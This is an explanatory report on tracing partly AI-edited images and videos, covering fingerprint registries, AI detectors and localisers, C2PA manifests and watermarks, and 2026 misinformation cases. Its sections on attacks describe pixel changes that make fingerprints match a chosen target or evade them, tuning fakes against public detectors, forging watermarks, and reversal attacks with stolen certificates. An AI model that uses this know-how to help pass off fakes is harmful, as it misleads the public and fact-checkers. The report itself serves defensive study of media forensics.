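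The boat in the flood photograph is even harder to match because it fills only 15% of the frame. A checker would have a better chance searching with a crop of the boat alone, although the generator's registered picture would include the background that the forger removed.

A partly edited picture is easier to trace than a reused fragment. Kazempourradi and colleagues edited patches covering between 1% and 25% of 500 registered pictures, and the copy-detection model SSCD still ranked the right original first for 98% of the edited copies. However, its similarity score often fell below the threshold for a match. With 1% of the picture edited, 99% of copies passed the threshold, but with a quarter edited, only 33% did.

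Once a checker has the original, software can align the two pictures and subtract one from the other. This located the edited pixels with an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 means no missed pixels and no false ones. A press agency could outline the boat this way without a watermark or manifest, but only if it had kept the photograph as well as its fingerprint code. Like the map from a tamper-localising mark, the outline would also include the caption and wouldn't show that AI made the boat.

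### Finding a clip inside a longer recording

Averaging descriptors over a long video hides a short clip, just as an average score hides a short insert in audio. Software therefore computes a descriptor for each second or so and compares every second of one video with every second of the other. *The 2023 Video Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Pizzi, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues, 2023) explains the method.

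Suppose a news programme reuses seconds 100 to 110 of the mayor's interview at its own seconds 20 to 30. In a grid that compares each moment of the programme with each moment of the interview, the reused clip appears as a diagonal line of high similarity. A sped-up copy gives a line with a different slope, and two clips give two lines. An alignment program searches for runs of matches that advance in order through both recordings, which helps it ignore isolated false matches, such as those between blank frames.

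In the 2023 contest, teams checked about 8,000 edited and unedited videos for material copied from 40,000 reference videos. Most contained none. The winning team scored 91.5% on a measure that combines finding copied clips and marking their start and end, while the organisers' baseline scored 44.1%. Speed changes and multiple inserted clips were among the easiest edits. The hardest were crops, overlays onto a screenshot, and collages of several videos, such as a video-call grid. Two of the top three teams detected collages and processed each part separately. The organisers had removed all sound, so the results apply only to pictures.

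*A Large-scale Comprehensive Dataset and Copy-overlap Aware Evaluation Protocol* (2022) found that picture-in-picture, severe crops and filming a screen often left no visible line in the similarity grid. *VSCD* (2026) lists later methods, including one from 2024 that gives each frame an extra descriptor for small regions, but notes that these methods locate matching stretches of time, not matching pixels.

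The most recent comparison, by Kazempourradi and colleagues, suggests that small regions are still hard to match. The table shows how often each fingerprint ranked the right clip first out of 443 clips.

| Video fingerprint | Crop to 50% | Half size over another clip | 2.5 seconds inserted into 5 seconds | Simulated screen recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vPDQ (soft hash per second) | 0% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
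| TMK+PDQF (soft hashes combined over time) | 2% | 0% | 58% | 99% |
| DINOv2, averaged over the clip | 92% | 20% | 96% | 95% |
| SSCD, averaged over the clip | 98% | 11% | 95% | 99% |

Averaging did well on the inserted clips because they made up half of each video, so this result is weak evidence of how it would perform on a ten-second clip in an hour-long video. Ranking the right clip first is also easier than passing a threshold. Across all 24 edits, averaged SSCD ranked the right clip first 96% of the time, but only 54% of the copies passed a threshold meant to limit false matches to 1%.

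Audio fingerprints find excerpts more reliably. Chromaprint, an open tool, matched every five-second excerpt of a 30-second track and usually placed them within half a second of their true position. In principle, fingerprinting could expose the mayor's cloned sentence. The audio before the insert would match the registered interview, the audio after it would match three seconds late, and the seconds in between would match nothing. However, a genuine sentence from another interview would leave the same gap.

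Some audio fingerprints survive mixing better than others. When other music was playing just as loudly, Chromaprint found 27% of tracks and audfprint, which records prominent peaks in the sound spectrum, found 88%. A pitch shift of a quarter of a semitone was typically enough to make either fail.

### What a match establishes

A match is evidence that a fragment resembles a registered item, but it doesn't prove that the fragment came from that item. Pizzi and colleagues kept examples of near-identical videos with different origins, such as two cyclists filmed at the same spot. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' product catalogue, the same design appeared in several colours or mountings. When these variants counted as separate items, no method identified more than 24% of edited copies at the 1% false-match setting. A burst of press photographs would pose the same problem.

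A match also doesn't show who made the rest of the file or whether the registered item was authentic. A dated entry shows that the item existed by that date, but somebody could have registered a doctored picture. If a search finds nothing, the fragment may be unregistered.

If an AI company logged a fingerprint of everything its generator produced, a match on the boat could lead a checker to that company. But people also upload real photographs for small AI repairs. If the log included the repaired versions, the untouched street photograph might match an entry in this log of AI output.

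### Why Microsoft keeps fingerprints for investigators

Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprinting is "not a viable path to high-confidence validation", mainly because of collisions, attacks, and the cost of storing and maintaining the database. They still consider it valuable for manual forensics in high-risk cases. In their scheme, a fingerprint match without a manifest or watermark gets the lowest confidence rating, and a person has to review it.

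A collision occurs when two different works get the same or nearly the same code. If a single comparison gives a false match with probability *p*, searching *N* items gives *Np* false matches on average. The table starts from *p* = 10⁻⁷, the main setting in Kazempourradi and colleagues' image tests.

| Items in the registry | Average false matches per search at *p* = 10⁻⁷ | *p* needed for 0.01 false matches per search |
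|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 million | 1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 billion | 10,000 | 10⁻¹³ |

The last row roughly corresponds to the number of images and videos Google says it has watermarked. The benchmark could not measure error rates below 10⁻⁸, and at 10⁻⁸ the 64-bit codes had no usable threshold. Searching for fragments adds false matches, as it does with watermarks.

Attacks are at least as serious a problem. By changing each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, Kazempourradi and colleagues made 87% of unrelated pictures match a chosen target under the strongest copy-detection network. An attacker could use this to link a fake picture of a flood to an agency's genuine photograph. Under PDQ, only 6% of unrelated pictures matched the target even with changes of 16 levels, but changes of 8 levels hid 97% of registered pictures from it.

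Storage is the weakest of the three reasons, at least for still pictures. A PDQ code takes 32 bytes, so 100 billion of them would fit in 3.2 terabytes. Human review also needs thumbnails, which take far more space. Young and colleagues also warn that an operator may be unable to move an existing database to a better hash. This problem is likely if nobody kept the originals.

Fingerprints have nevertheless been in use for years, and Young and colleagues cite Google's Content ID for copyright and PhotoDNA for child abuse images. These systems have a narrower task than establishing provenance, because they only check whether an upload contains an item on a known list, and a match is a reason to act whatever else is in the file. A rights holder can review a doubtful match, and catching most plain reposts is useful even if cropped copies get through. A provenance label that appears automatically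 under a news photograph has no such margin for error, so the success of these older systems does not contradict Microsoft's judgement.

### Who would keep the registry

For a platform to trace the flood photograph, the press agency and the company whose image generator made the boat would both have to register their pictures. The platform would need access to both databases and would have to compute the same codes. C2PA publishes a list of approved soft-binding methods, which in September 2026 contained 44 watermarks and nine fingerprints. Only one of the fingerprints, the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), is an open standard that covers several kinds of media, and it recognised 43% of edited pictures in Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests. Most of the other fingerprints are proprietary services, so a platform would depend on each owner to run the search.

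C2PA has defined a common interface for such lookups but hasn't specified who should run the databases. The Content Authenticity Initiative suggests a cloud host or a distributed ledger. Young and colleagues want research into a central or decentralised collection of companies' manifest stores that trusted parties could access. Industry programmes already share PDQ hashes, which is a precedent for cooperation. The operator of a shared registry would also have to vet new entries and prevent tampering, since an attacker who could add or delete entries would control what matches.

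Open access to a fingerprint database conflicts with privacy. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a network to rebuild thumbnails from stored descriptors, and the thumbnails showed recognisable colours, layouts and types of object. Scrambling the codes with a secret key defeated this attack when the attacker didn't have the key, but then only people with the key can compute a code to search for. A log of generated output would also show what a company's users had been making. The Content Authenticity Initiative accepts that some photojournalists may not want to store anything about their pictures on a server, and a search for their work would then find nothing.

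## How well do AI detectors judge partly synthetic media?

If the generator that made the boat added no mark and nobody registered the original photograph, a checker has only the traces that generation and editing left in the pixels. AI detectors turn these traces into one score for the whole file, and forgery localisers turn them into a map of the pixels that were probably changed.

### Traces in the pixels

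*LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) groups published detectors into three families. Some are networks that look for the odd frequency patterns a generator leaves when it enlarges a small internal picture to full size. Others put a simple classifier on top of a general-purpose image model such as CLIP. The rest measure how a picture changes when software rebuilds or disturbs it.

Rebuilding a picture can help show whether it was generated because most current generators finish a picture with the same kind of component, the decoder half of an autoencoder (a pair of networks that compress a picture and reconstruct it). *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) explains that a generated picture barely changes on a second trip through its autoencoder, while a photograph changes more. However, the trace is very specific to the decoder. With the generator's exact decoder, a test of this kind caught 94%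 to 100% of pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion at a false-positive rate of 5%, but it caught only 7% to 42% with near-identical versions of the same decoders.

Localisers compare one part of a picture with another. Camera sensors add faint noise and JPEG compression leaves regular marks, so a region with different noise or a different compression history probably came from somewhere else. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (Uluirmak and Kurban, 2026) describes tools including TruFor, which combines colour with a learned noise fingerprint, and CAT-Net, which learns the marks of JPEG compression.

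### The right answer for the flood photograph

If an AI-generated boat is added to a real photograph of a street and fills 15% of the frame, a detector score of 0.15 would be wrong. The score expresses confidence, so 0.15 would mean that the picture is probably genuine. The score should be near 0 if the detector is judging whether a generator made the whole picture, and near 1 if it is judging whether the picture contains any AI-generated content. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on the second question. Neither score would show that the street is real. To answer correctly, a detector would have to outline the boat and find no AI traces elsewhere.

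Most detectors learn from pictures that are entirely genuine or entirely synthetic, so their training doesn't establish how they should score a mixture. As a rough model, suppose a detector scored each part of the frame and averaged the results, giving 0.9 to AI-made parts and 0.1 to camera parts. The flood photograph would score 0.22 and pass as genuine. If the editing program had sent the whole picture through an autoencoder, the street would also carry the autoencoder's trace, and the photograph would score 0.9 with the same amount of invented content.

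The detector in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how social media might credit AI content, labels a picture AI-generated at a score of 0.5 or more but cannot show which region is responsible. It did better on fully generated pictures than on 100 AI-edited photographs.

### Pasted patches and regenerated pictures

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, separated the two cases. They used three versions of each of 30,000 photographs: the original, an inpainting model's output, and that output with the original pixels copied back outside the edited area. Both edited versions contain the same invented content. The table gives each detector's accuracy on a mixture of genuine and edited pictures, where guessing would score 50%.

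| Detector | Accuracy, whole picture regenerated | Accuracy, only the patch pasted in | Edited pictures caught, patch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91% | 55% | 10% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 93% | 56% | 12% |
| DDA | 98% | 58% | 20% |
| B-Free | 97% | 81% | 65% |

B-Free's result looks much better than the others, but the detector was only 56% accurate on edits covering up to a fifth of the frame. Those edits made up 76% of the collection, and the boat falls in that size range.

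Further tests show that another detector, Corvi2023, had been responding to the effects of the autoencoder. It flagged 1% of untouched photographs and 91% of photographs that had been through the autoencoder without being edited. It still flagged 88% of inpainted pictures after the researchers put the real object back and kept the regenerated background. A detector like this would be reacting to the street in the flood photograph.

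Detectors do somewhat better when given only the edited patch. On the patch alone, Corvi2023 judged 75% of pictures correctly and a CLIP-based detector 87%, but the two commercial services managed only 60% and 65%. If someone already suspects part of a picture, it is therefore worth trying to crop to that part before running a detector.

Editing tools commonly paste the patch back into the original image. Nebioglu and colleagues list Photoshop's Generative Fill and options in two popular open-source tools that do this. As noted earlier, the same step protected local watermarks from damage by inpainting. A program that keeps the original pixels therefore preserves any watermark in them but removes most of what whole-image detectors rely on. This trade-off is worthwhile only when there is a watermark.

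Localisers have the opposite weakness. In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on photographs in which a model had replaced an object or a random rectangle. The table gives F1 scores (1 is a perfect outline) for the three that did best on pasted patches.

| Localiser | F1, patch pasted in | F1, whole picture regenerated |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 |
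| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 |

CAT-Net outlines pasted patches well, with an F1 of 0.89, which for a single picture equals an intersection over union of 0.80. Once an image is fully regenerated, every region has the same history, so there are no differences between regions to compare.

Retraining on regenerated pictures raised TruFor's score to 0.78 and MMFusion's to 0.74. But versions trained on one family of generators did poorly on the others, and versions trained only on edited objects learned to detect objects. In one test picture, the retrained TruFor outlined a tennis racket that nobody had targeted and missed the altered patch behind it. A tool with this bias might outline the boat simply because it is the most prominent thing in the street, and would outline a real boat for the same reason.

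Whole-image detectors did well on pictures regenerated by older models. Mareen and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen edited picture higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, where 0.5 is guessing. The detector B-Free reached 1.00 on object edits by Stable Diffusion 2 and its successor SDXL, but 0.85 to 0.88 on edits by the newer FLUX.1 models. Of 17 detectors, 11 scored above 0.8 on at least one of the older models, but only four scored above 0.8 on every FLUX.1 set.

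### The size of the edit

Pandolfini and colleagues used about 337,000 edited pictures to test detectors that had been trained only on whole ones. All the detectors performed near chance when the edit covered less than 5% of the frame. Results improved substantially above 20%, but the best detector matched its performance on fully synthetic pictures only once the edit covered about 65%.

Their comparison of generators is harder to interpret because the edits differed in size. The best detector had an AUC of 0.88 for LaMa, an older inpainting network, and 0.43 for Adobe Firefly, which means it tended to score Firefly's edits as *more* genuine than real photographs. LaMa's edits covered 56% of the frame on average and Firefly's 5.5%, so size may explain much of the gap. The same imbalance probably explains why the detectors seemed to do better on pasted patches than on full regeneration, the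 reverse of Nebioglu and colleagues' result, since most of the pasted patches came from the collection with the very large edits.

Some edits change most of a picture but leave its real subject in place. Uluirmak and Kurban made 25,624 images by replacing or altering the background in photographs with one dominant subject. Localisers trained on ordinary splicing marked the real subject as the fake part, presumably because a person in front of a generated scene looks pasted on.

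The benchmarks differ too much for a ranking, but they can be set side by side.

| Benchmark | Generators | Share of picture edited | Whole-image result | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandolfini and colleagues | Ten, including Firefly and FLUX.1 | Averages from 5.5% to 56% | Best AUC 0.68 overall; near 0.5 for edits under 5% | Not tested |
| Nebioglu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4, OpenJourney, Kandinsky 2.2 | Median about 4% | Commercial services 91–93% accurate if regenerated, 55–56% if pasted | Mean intersection over union at most 0.49, after retraining |
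| Mareen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL, Firefly, FLUX.1 | Mostly under 20% | Best average AUC 0.95, regenerated pictures only | F1 up to 0.89 if pasted, 0.14 if regenerated |
| Uluirmak and Kurban | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Kandinsky 2.2, FLUX.1 and others | A local region or the whole background | AUC at most 0.75 before retraining, about 0.95 after | F1 on local edits 0.27 before retraining, 0.44 after |

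The last row is the closest to a fair test of how well tools outline a small object, because Uluirmak and Kurban also included authentic pictures that had been through the same processing. The best retrained tool reached only 0.44.

### Compression, resizing and reposting

A single pass through a platform's software can hide a generator's traces. Pandey's detector, which uses only the autoencoder trace, lost 19 to 27 percentage points after either a mild blur or one resize and JPEG save. A detector that relies more on a picture's content lost at most 8 points.

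Training makes a large difference to how well detectors handle compression. On edited images that Stable Diffusion 2 had fully regenerated, saving the files at JPEG quality 60 cut PatchCraft's AUC from 0.98 to 0.60, but DIMD's only from 1.00 to 0.99. Pandolfini and colleagues trained their own detectors on repeatedly compressed images, and compression hardly affected them, though their average performance on edited images was already low.

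Combining detectors does not prevent errors on heavily compressed files if the detectors all depend on the same fine detail. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a group of five detectors misjudged 106 of 2,000 images, and 66 of those errors were false alarms. The errors fell mainly on heavily compressed files: the typical misjudged image had 0.26 bytes per pixel, compared with 0.36 for the typical correctly judged image.

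Localisers lose much more accuracy when a picture is resized with an AI upscaler than with ordinary interpolation. Mareen and colleagues enlarged pictures containing pasted patches to four times their size, then shrank them back. CAT-Net's F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.73 with ordinary interpolation and to 0.07 with Real-ESRGAN, a popular AI upscaler. Someone who upscaled the flood photograph just to sharpen it could leave a localiser unable to outline the boat.

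These tests imitate what platforms do, but none appears to have involved uploading partly edited pictures to a real platform. Collections of pictures from the web also have problems. Pandey found that every genuine picture in Chameleon, a widely used collection, is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 generated pictures is, so a program that checked only the width would appear to be an excellent detector.

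### Genuine photographs that AI has processed

Photographers now use AI to denoise, sharpen and upscale pictures without changing what they show, and many detectors respond to this processing. Uluirmak and Kurban sent genuine photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and then restored the main subject, so that nothing in the scene had changed. The detector B-Free flagged 94% of them, compared with 35% of the untouched photographs. An AI tool that only adjusted colours raised the rate from 35% to 44%. The rate for untouched photographs is high partly because the researchers chose the threshold with the best F1 on a collection in which 55% of the pictures were edited. With that mix, a detector that separates edited from unedited pictures poorly gets its best F1 by flagging many pictures.

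Retouching real faces can raise a detector's false alarm rate. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) measured one detector's false alarms on real faces at 21.7% before retouching, 33.3% after slight skin smoothing and 35.0% after heavy brightening. Heavy smoothing lowered false alarms to 20.5%, but the detector then missed 39.3% of forged faces, up from 27.1%. File formats may also become a cause of false alarms. According to *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024), detectors tend to classify genuine pictures as synthetic after compression with JPEG AI, a standard that uses neural networks, and the tendency grows with the amount of compression.

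Phones apply AI to a picture before the owner sees it. Von Stryk and Keuper ran 12 detectors on 9,115 unedited smartphone photographs and found false alarm rates of 17% to 91%. The way they set the thresholds explains much of this. They set each one at the point where the detector wrongly flagged genuine pictures as often as it missed AI ones in a recent test collection. The best detector had an AUC of only 0.62 on that collection, and a detector that guesses would flag half the genuine pictures at such a threshold. Only 0.03% of the full pool of phone photographs came from models released in 2021 or later. The study is good evidence that these detectors fail on current material, but it does not show how much the AI in new phones adds to the failure.

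It also shows that a detector's published false alarm rate is a poor guide to its rate in other settings. One detector, UnivFD, flagged 0.2% of the phone photographs when its threshold was chosen on older synthetic pictures and 39.1% when it was chosen on recent ones. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) compares false alarms on ordinary photographs across eight collections. Averaged across those collections, the rates for its eight specialised visual detectors ranged from 3.9% for OmniAID to 42.1% for Effort. Effort's rate was 14% on one collection and 98% on another.

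A detector would sometimes be right to flag a photograph that nobody has edited. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Samsung and the University of Toronto, shows a licence plate on which AI zoom turned an R into an A and an M into an N, so an investigator would read the wrong plate number. The paper proposes storing 180 kilobytes of extra data from which software can rebuild an approximation of the picture before the enhancement. Young and colleagues expect detectors to have difficulty telling cosmetic changes from editorial ones, and the plate shows why, since the same kind of processing is harmless on a brick wall.

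### When one picture in a hundred is edited

Suppose a platform checks 100,000 photographs, 1,000 of which contain an AI edit. Going by Nebioglu and colleagues' figures, Hive's commercial detector flags about 0.6% of genuine photographs, which is unusually low. The table shows the results if every editor regenerated the whole picture, and if every editor pasted only the AI-generated patch into the original.

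| | Whole picture regenerated | Only the patch pasted in |
|---|---|---|
| Edited pictures flagged | 834 of 1,000 | 102 of 1,000 |
| Genuine pictures flagged | 594 of 99,000 | 594 of 99,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 58% | 15% |
| Chance that an unflagged picture is edited | 0.17% | 0.90% |

If 1% of photographs contain a pasted patch, about six in seven flags are false alarms. A clean result is almost useless too, because it lowers the chance of an edit only from 1% to 0.9%. If AI processing in phones raised the false alarm rate to 5%, only 2% of flags would be correct.

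The same detector is more useful on a news desk that examines only pictures it already doubts. If half of 1,000 such pictures have a pasted patch, the detector flags 51 of them and about three genuine ones, so 94% of its flags are correct. It misses the other 449 edited pictures, which make up nearly half of the pictures it passes. The desk could reasonably act on a flag, but it shouldn't clear a picture just because the detector passed it.

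### A last line of defence

Young and colleagues see detectors as a last resort for media that signing, watermarking and fingerprinting have missed. They also see them as the main defence against people who deliberately use open-source or custom-built models, since nobody can make those people add a mark.

They worry that a better detector may do more harm when it fails. As accuracy improves, people trust the results more, so a fake that the most reputable detector misses will be the most convincing. The tests on pasted patches show how this could happen unnoticed. Hive's flags were correct 94% of the time when genuine and edited pictures were equally common, so a moderator who reviewed only the flagged pictures would think the tool very reliable and never see the 90% of edits it missed.

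Public access to a detector creates a further risk, because anyone can keep adjusting a fake until it passes. Young and colleagues recommend limiting access to trusted partners, capping the number of queries and withholding confidence scores, which help an attacker more than a plain "real" or "fake". They also advise training detectors on such attacks. In their experiments, this training cut the success rate of attackers who couldn't see inside the detector from 41% to 2%.

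Detectors have the best chance of catching an unmarked synthetic boat when the file has changed little since the edit. If the forger pasted in only the boat, a localiser such as CAT-Net has a good chance of outlining it, along with the caption, which was also pasted in. If the forger's program regenerated the whole picture, the localiser will probably find nothing, but a whole-image detector may flag it. Running both tools therefore covers more cases, and an outline gives a person specific things to check, such as whether the boat's shadow fits the street or whether anyone else photographed the boat. Neither tool is likely to help much once the picture has been screen-recorded and posted on a second platform, so anyone using them should ask for the earliest copy.

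## Can several signals together settle the origin of a mixed file?

Different kinds of handling destroy different signals. Uploading a file often strips its signed manifest but leaves its watermark readable, and an AI edit that erases a watermark may leave the picture similar enough to the original for a fingerprint match. Engineers therefore link the methods, so that a checker can use a watermark or fingerprint to find the manifest.

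### Looking up a lost manifest

A company has to set this up before it publishes a file. The image generator that made the boat, for example, would add a watermark carrying an identifier, compute the hash of the marked picture, and sign a manifest containing that hash. The watermark has to come first because it changes the pixels and therefore the hash. The company would then store a copy of the manifest on a server under the identifier, along with a fingerprint that leads to the same manifest.

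A checker who later receives a copy first looks for a manifest in the file. If the manifest is valid and its hash matches the contents, Young and colleagues see no need to go further. Otherwise the checker decodes the watermark, uses its identifier to find the stored manifest, and compares the hash in that manifest with the file. If the watermark is unreadable, the checker searches for similar fingerprints, and a person reviews the candidates.

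Suppose that 10% of reposted copies still have a valid manifest, a decoder can read the full identifier in 70% of the rest, and a fingerprint search finds half of what remains. Combining the three methods would give the checker a manifest for 86.5% of copies, compared with 10% for metadata alone. But the processing that removed the manifest has usually recompressed the picture as well, so most of the recovered manifests will not match the copy exactly, and the checker will learn where the copy came from but not how it has been changed since.

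### Sixty combinations and two routes to high confidence

Young and colleagues worked out how much confidence each combination of results deserves. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a company generates and signs the media in a secure cloud service, uses all three methods, and keeps databases linking every identifier and fingerprint to a manifest.

The attached manifest can give three results: present with a matching hash, present with a different hash, or absent. The watermark and the fingerprint can each give five, because the checker may also be unable to reach the lookup service or find the manifest in the database. That makes 75 combinations, of which the researchers list 60 that attacks or errors could produce. The table groups them by the best evidence available.

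| Best evidence the checker finds | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| An attached manifest that matches the file | 16 | High |
| A watermark leading to a stored manifest that matches the file | 4 | High |
| A watermark leading to a stored manifest that does not match | 10 | Low |
| Only a fingerprint match | 18 | Lowest |
| Nothing usable | 12 | None |

Some combinations are far more common than others, so the 20 of 60 that give high confidence may not cover a third of files. Young and colleagues expect most files to end up with nothing usable until C2PA is more widespread.

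High confidence means only that the file is the one the signer signed and that nobody has changed the statements in the manifest. Microsoft can vouch for the accuracy of those statements only when it has generated and signed the media on its own servers.

The watermark route helps with few files because it still requires an exact hash match. It helps when a program has deleted the manifest without changing the image data, or when somebody has replaced the manifest with one that does not fit the file. Recompressing the picture even once puts it in the "low" row, even if the decoder reads every bit of the watermark correctly.

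A fingerprint never raises confidence in a file's origin to high, but it can expose a forged watermark. If somebody copied the boat picture's watermark into a portrait, the watermark's identifier would lead to the boat picture's manifest, but the portrait's fingerprint would not match the one on record for the boat picture.

### Where a composite falls

After someone pastes the boat into the street photograph, the boat's watermark may still lead to the generator's manifest. That manifest contains the hash of the complete boat picture, which doesn't match the flood photograph. The press agency's fingerprint may lead to the original street photograph, but that photograph's hash doesn't match either. Both lookups are correct, but neither deserves high confidence under Microsoft's scheme.

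Restoring high confidence requires a newly signed manifest after the paste, another after the caption and crop, and another after the upload. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms explore adding manifests when they transform media.

A signature made on an ordinary computer gives less assurance, because the computer's owner can alter the program that writes the manifest. The manifest could then be false from the start.

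Microsoft's list, which Young and colleagues describe as illustrative, leaves out a combination that honest composites would often produce. If the editing program signs the flood photograph and the boat's watermark survives, the file has a matching manifest and a watermark that leads to the manifest of a different picture. A checker who stops at the first valid manifest would never read the watermark. This does no harm if the editor listed the boat as AI-made, but if the editor hid the boat's origin or didn't know it, the watermark may be the only evidence left that the boat is AI-made.

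The low-confidence results may be the most useful ones to someone investigating the photograph. The two lookups could supply the original images of the street and the boat, and comparing them with the finished picture would show what somebody had combined. Young and colleagues recommend giving forensic investigators access to such results even when companies don't show them to the public.

### When a valid manifest and a watermark disagree

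*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, published in March 2026, examines pictures with a valid manifest that records only human editing and a watermark that identifies them as AI-made. Both signals pass their own tests, which can happen because the two systems work independently. Signing software records the edits reported to it and need not search the pixels for earlier marks, and a watermark decoder does not read the manifest. C2PA also does not require signers to declare that AI made a picture. The contradiction can arise without anyone breaking the cryptography, and an honest person could cause it by opening a marked picture in an editing program and exporting it.

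The researchers generated 500 pictures, marked them with Meta's Pixel Seal, and signed copies with either an accurate or a misleading manifest. They submitted one picture with each manifest to the Content Authenticity Initiative's public Verify tool. The tool displayed the picture as AI-generated with the accurate manifest and as human-edited with the misleading one. It warned only that it did not recognise the issuer of the researchers' certificate.

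Their solution is a joint check that reads both signals and compares them. They tested it on 3,500 pictures in seven sets of 500. One set had neither signal, one had only the watermark, one had two signals that agreed, and one had two that contradicted each other. The other three sets also had misleading manifests, but the researchers had compressed the pictures, cropped them by 10%, or put them through a simulated screenshot before signing. The check sorted every picture correctly, including all 2,000 with contradictions.

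Under these conditions, a perfect score was almost guaranteed. Decoders matched about 50% of the 256 bits in unmarked pictures and at least 90% in every marked one, so a cut-off of 75% separated them easily. A weaker watermark or harsher processing could close that gap, leaving the misleading manifest as the only signal. The researchers used a single watermark whose decoder and payload they knew, and tested only still images, none of them signed camera photographs. They did not try the check on any platform's moderation system.

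None of the pictures was a composite, and composites would make the rule less reliable. The check accepts a manifest as disclosing AI only if it contains the source type trainedAlgorithmicMedia. In the flood photograph's record, that label appears in the manifest for the first editing session but not in the active one. A program that read only the active manifest would treat a record that discloses AI as a contradiction. It would do the same with a manifest that used one of C2PA's two composite labels.

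The researchers call a contradictory file an "authenticated fake", which is too strong for mixed media. The signer may have hidden the use of AI, but an editor may also have pasted in a watermarked boat without knowing where it came from, or somebody may have forged the watermark. A contradiction is a good reason for a person to examine the file, and the joint check takes little extra work because it uses existing tools.

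### Reversal attacks

A reversal attack makes authentic media test as synthetic, or synthetic media test as authentic. In Microsoft's main example, every signal is accurate. An attacker opens a genuine photograph in a generative AI tool and uses the fill or erase feature to make an insignificant change. The tool then adds a watermark and signs a manifest recording that AI modified part of the picture.

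A checker that reads only the watermark reports that the picture is AI-generated or AI-modified, which the attacker can use to discredit the photograph. If the checker also reads the manifest, it can show a thumbnail of the original and the region that changed. For example, if the attacker had erased a lamp-post from a photograph of police beating a protester, a viewer could see at once that the edit did not affect the beating.

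This defence works only if the viewer gets the exact file, and the attacker decides which copy to circulate. A screenshot would remove the manifest but might leave the watermark readable. The watermark could still lead to a stored manifest with the thumbnail and the edited region, but its hash would not match the screenshot. A public tool that followed Microsoft's advice would therefore show neither the accusation nor the evidence against it.

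Attackers can also make a synthetic picture look authentic by removing its marks and signing it as a camera photograph with a stolen certificate. Young and colleagues accept that even a careful validator may display the false record while the signer remains on its list of trusted signers.

In another version, the attacker leaves the genuine photograph untouched and uses it as input to an image generator to make a similar synthetic picture. The attacker runs the new picture through an AI detector, which correctly identifies it as synthetic, and presents the result as proof that the original was fake. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against such claims. If photographers also stored their manifests in a shared database, a checker could recover the original record and its signing date.

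### Enhanced photographs in the news

In 2026 genuine pictures repeatedly acquired signs of AI, often because somebody had tried to improve them. One widely shared photograph from the war with Iran shows a local man in Kuwait confronting a kneeling American pilot who has just parachuted from his jet. AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) reports that the pilot seems to have four fingers on each hand and that the agency's fact-checkers found Google's SynthID watermark in the picture.

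The scene nevertheless appears to be real. A video showed the same moment, satellite imagery confirmed the location, and Kuwait had reportedly shot down three American planes by mistake that day. AFP also found an earlier version on Telegram that was identical but blurry, and somebody had probably used AI to sharpen it. The watermark correctly showed that Google's AI had processed the picture, but it did not show whether the event was real.

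AFP also describes a picture of a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq that carried the same kind of watermark. The original showed a much smaller fire and less smoke. A watermark checker would give the same result for both pictures, although AI had exaggerated the fire in this one and had mainly sharpened the other. Only a comparison with the earlier versions showed the difference.

A visible mark caused a similar problem after Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, met Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, in Paris on 4 January 2026. An enhanced copy of a photograph of the meeting carried the logo of Grok, an AI model from xAI. According to Gatekeepers News' *Presidency Debunks AI Claims Over Tinubu–Kagame Paris Photograph*, some social media users then claimed that the photograph was fake, and doubts persisted after the Nigerian Presidency's explanation.

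Visible distortion alone can raise suspicion. In April 2026 Scotland's First Minister, John Swinney, posted a campaign photograph with blurred faces and garbled signs, and at least two dozen users questioned whether it was real. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found news agency pictures of the same event with legible signs and a darker billboard (*SNP edited image sows confusion online*). Swinney's party said it had edited the picture quickly to brighten the billboard, but did not say whether it had used AI.

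The consequences were more serious for eight Iranian women whose portraits Donald Trump posted on 21 April, claiming that Iran was about to execute them. Alimardani (2026), in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*, writes that the portraits were real photographs with signs of AI retouching, such as smoothed skin and stylised black backgrounds. Iran's judiciary called the post "fake news", disputing the claim about executions, which was mostly wrong because only one of the women had a confirmed death sentence. The Iranian embassy in South Africa then posted eight AI-generated women with a mocking caption, which made it even harder to tell the real prisoners from invented ones.

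### A fake that a watermark exposed

In July 2026 a picture that appeared to show US senator Mitch McConnell on life support went viral on Reddit and X. The fact-checking site Snopes identified it as AI-generated with the help of a SynthID watermark that had survived screenshots and reposting, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Payne (2026) reports in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* that the watermark indicated OpenAI's tools. He also relied on visual inconsistencies and the lack of any evidence that the scene had taken place.

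This is a real success for watermarking, although the fake was a fairly easy case, because a generator had apparently made the whole frame.

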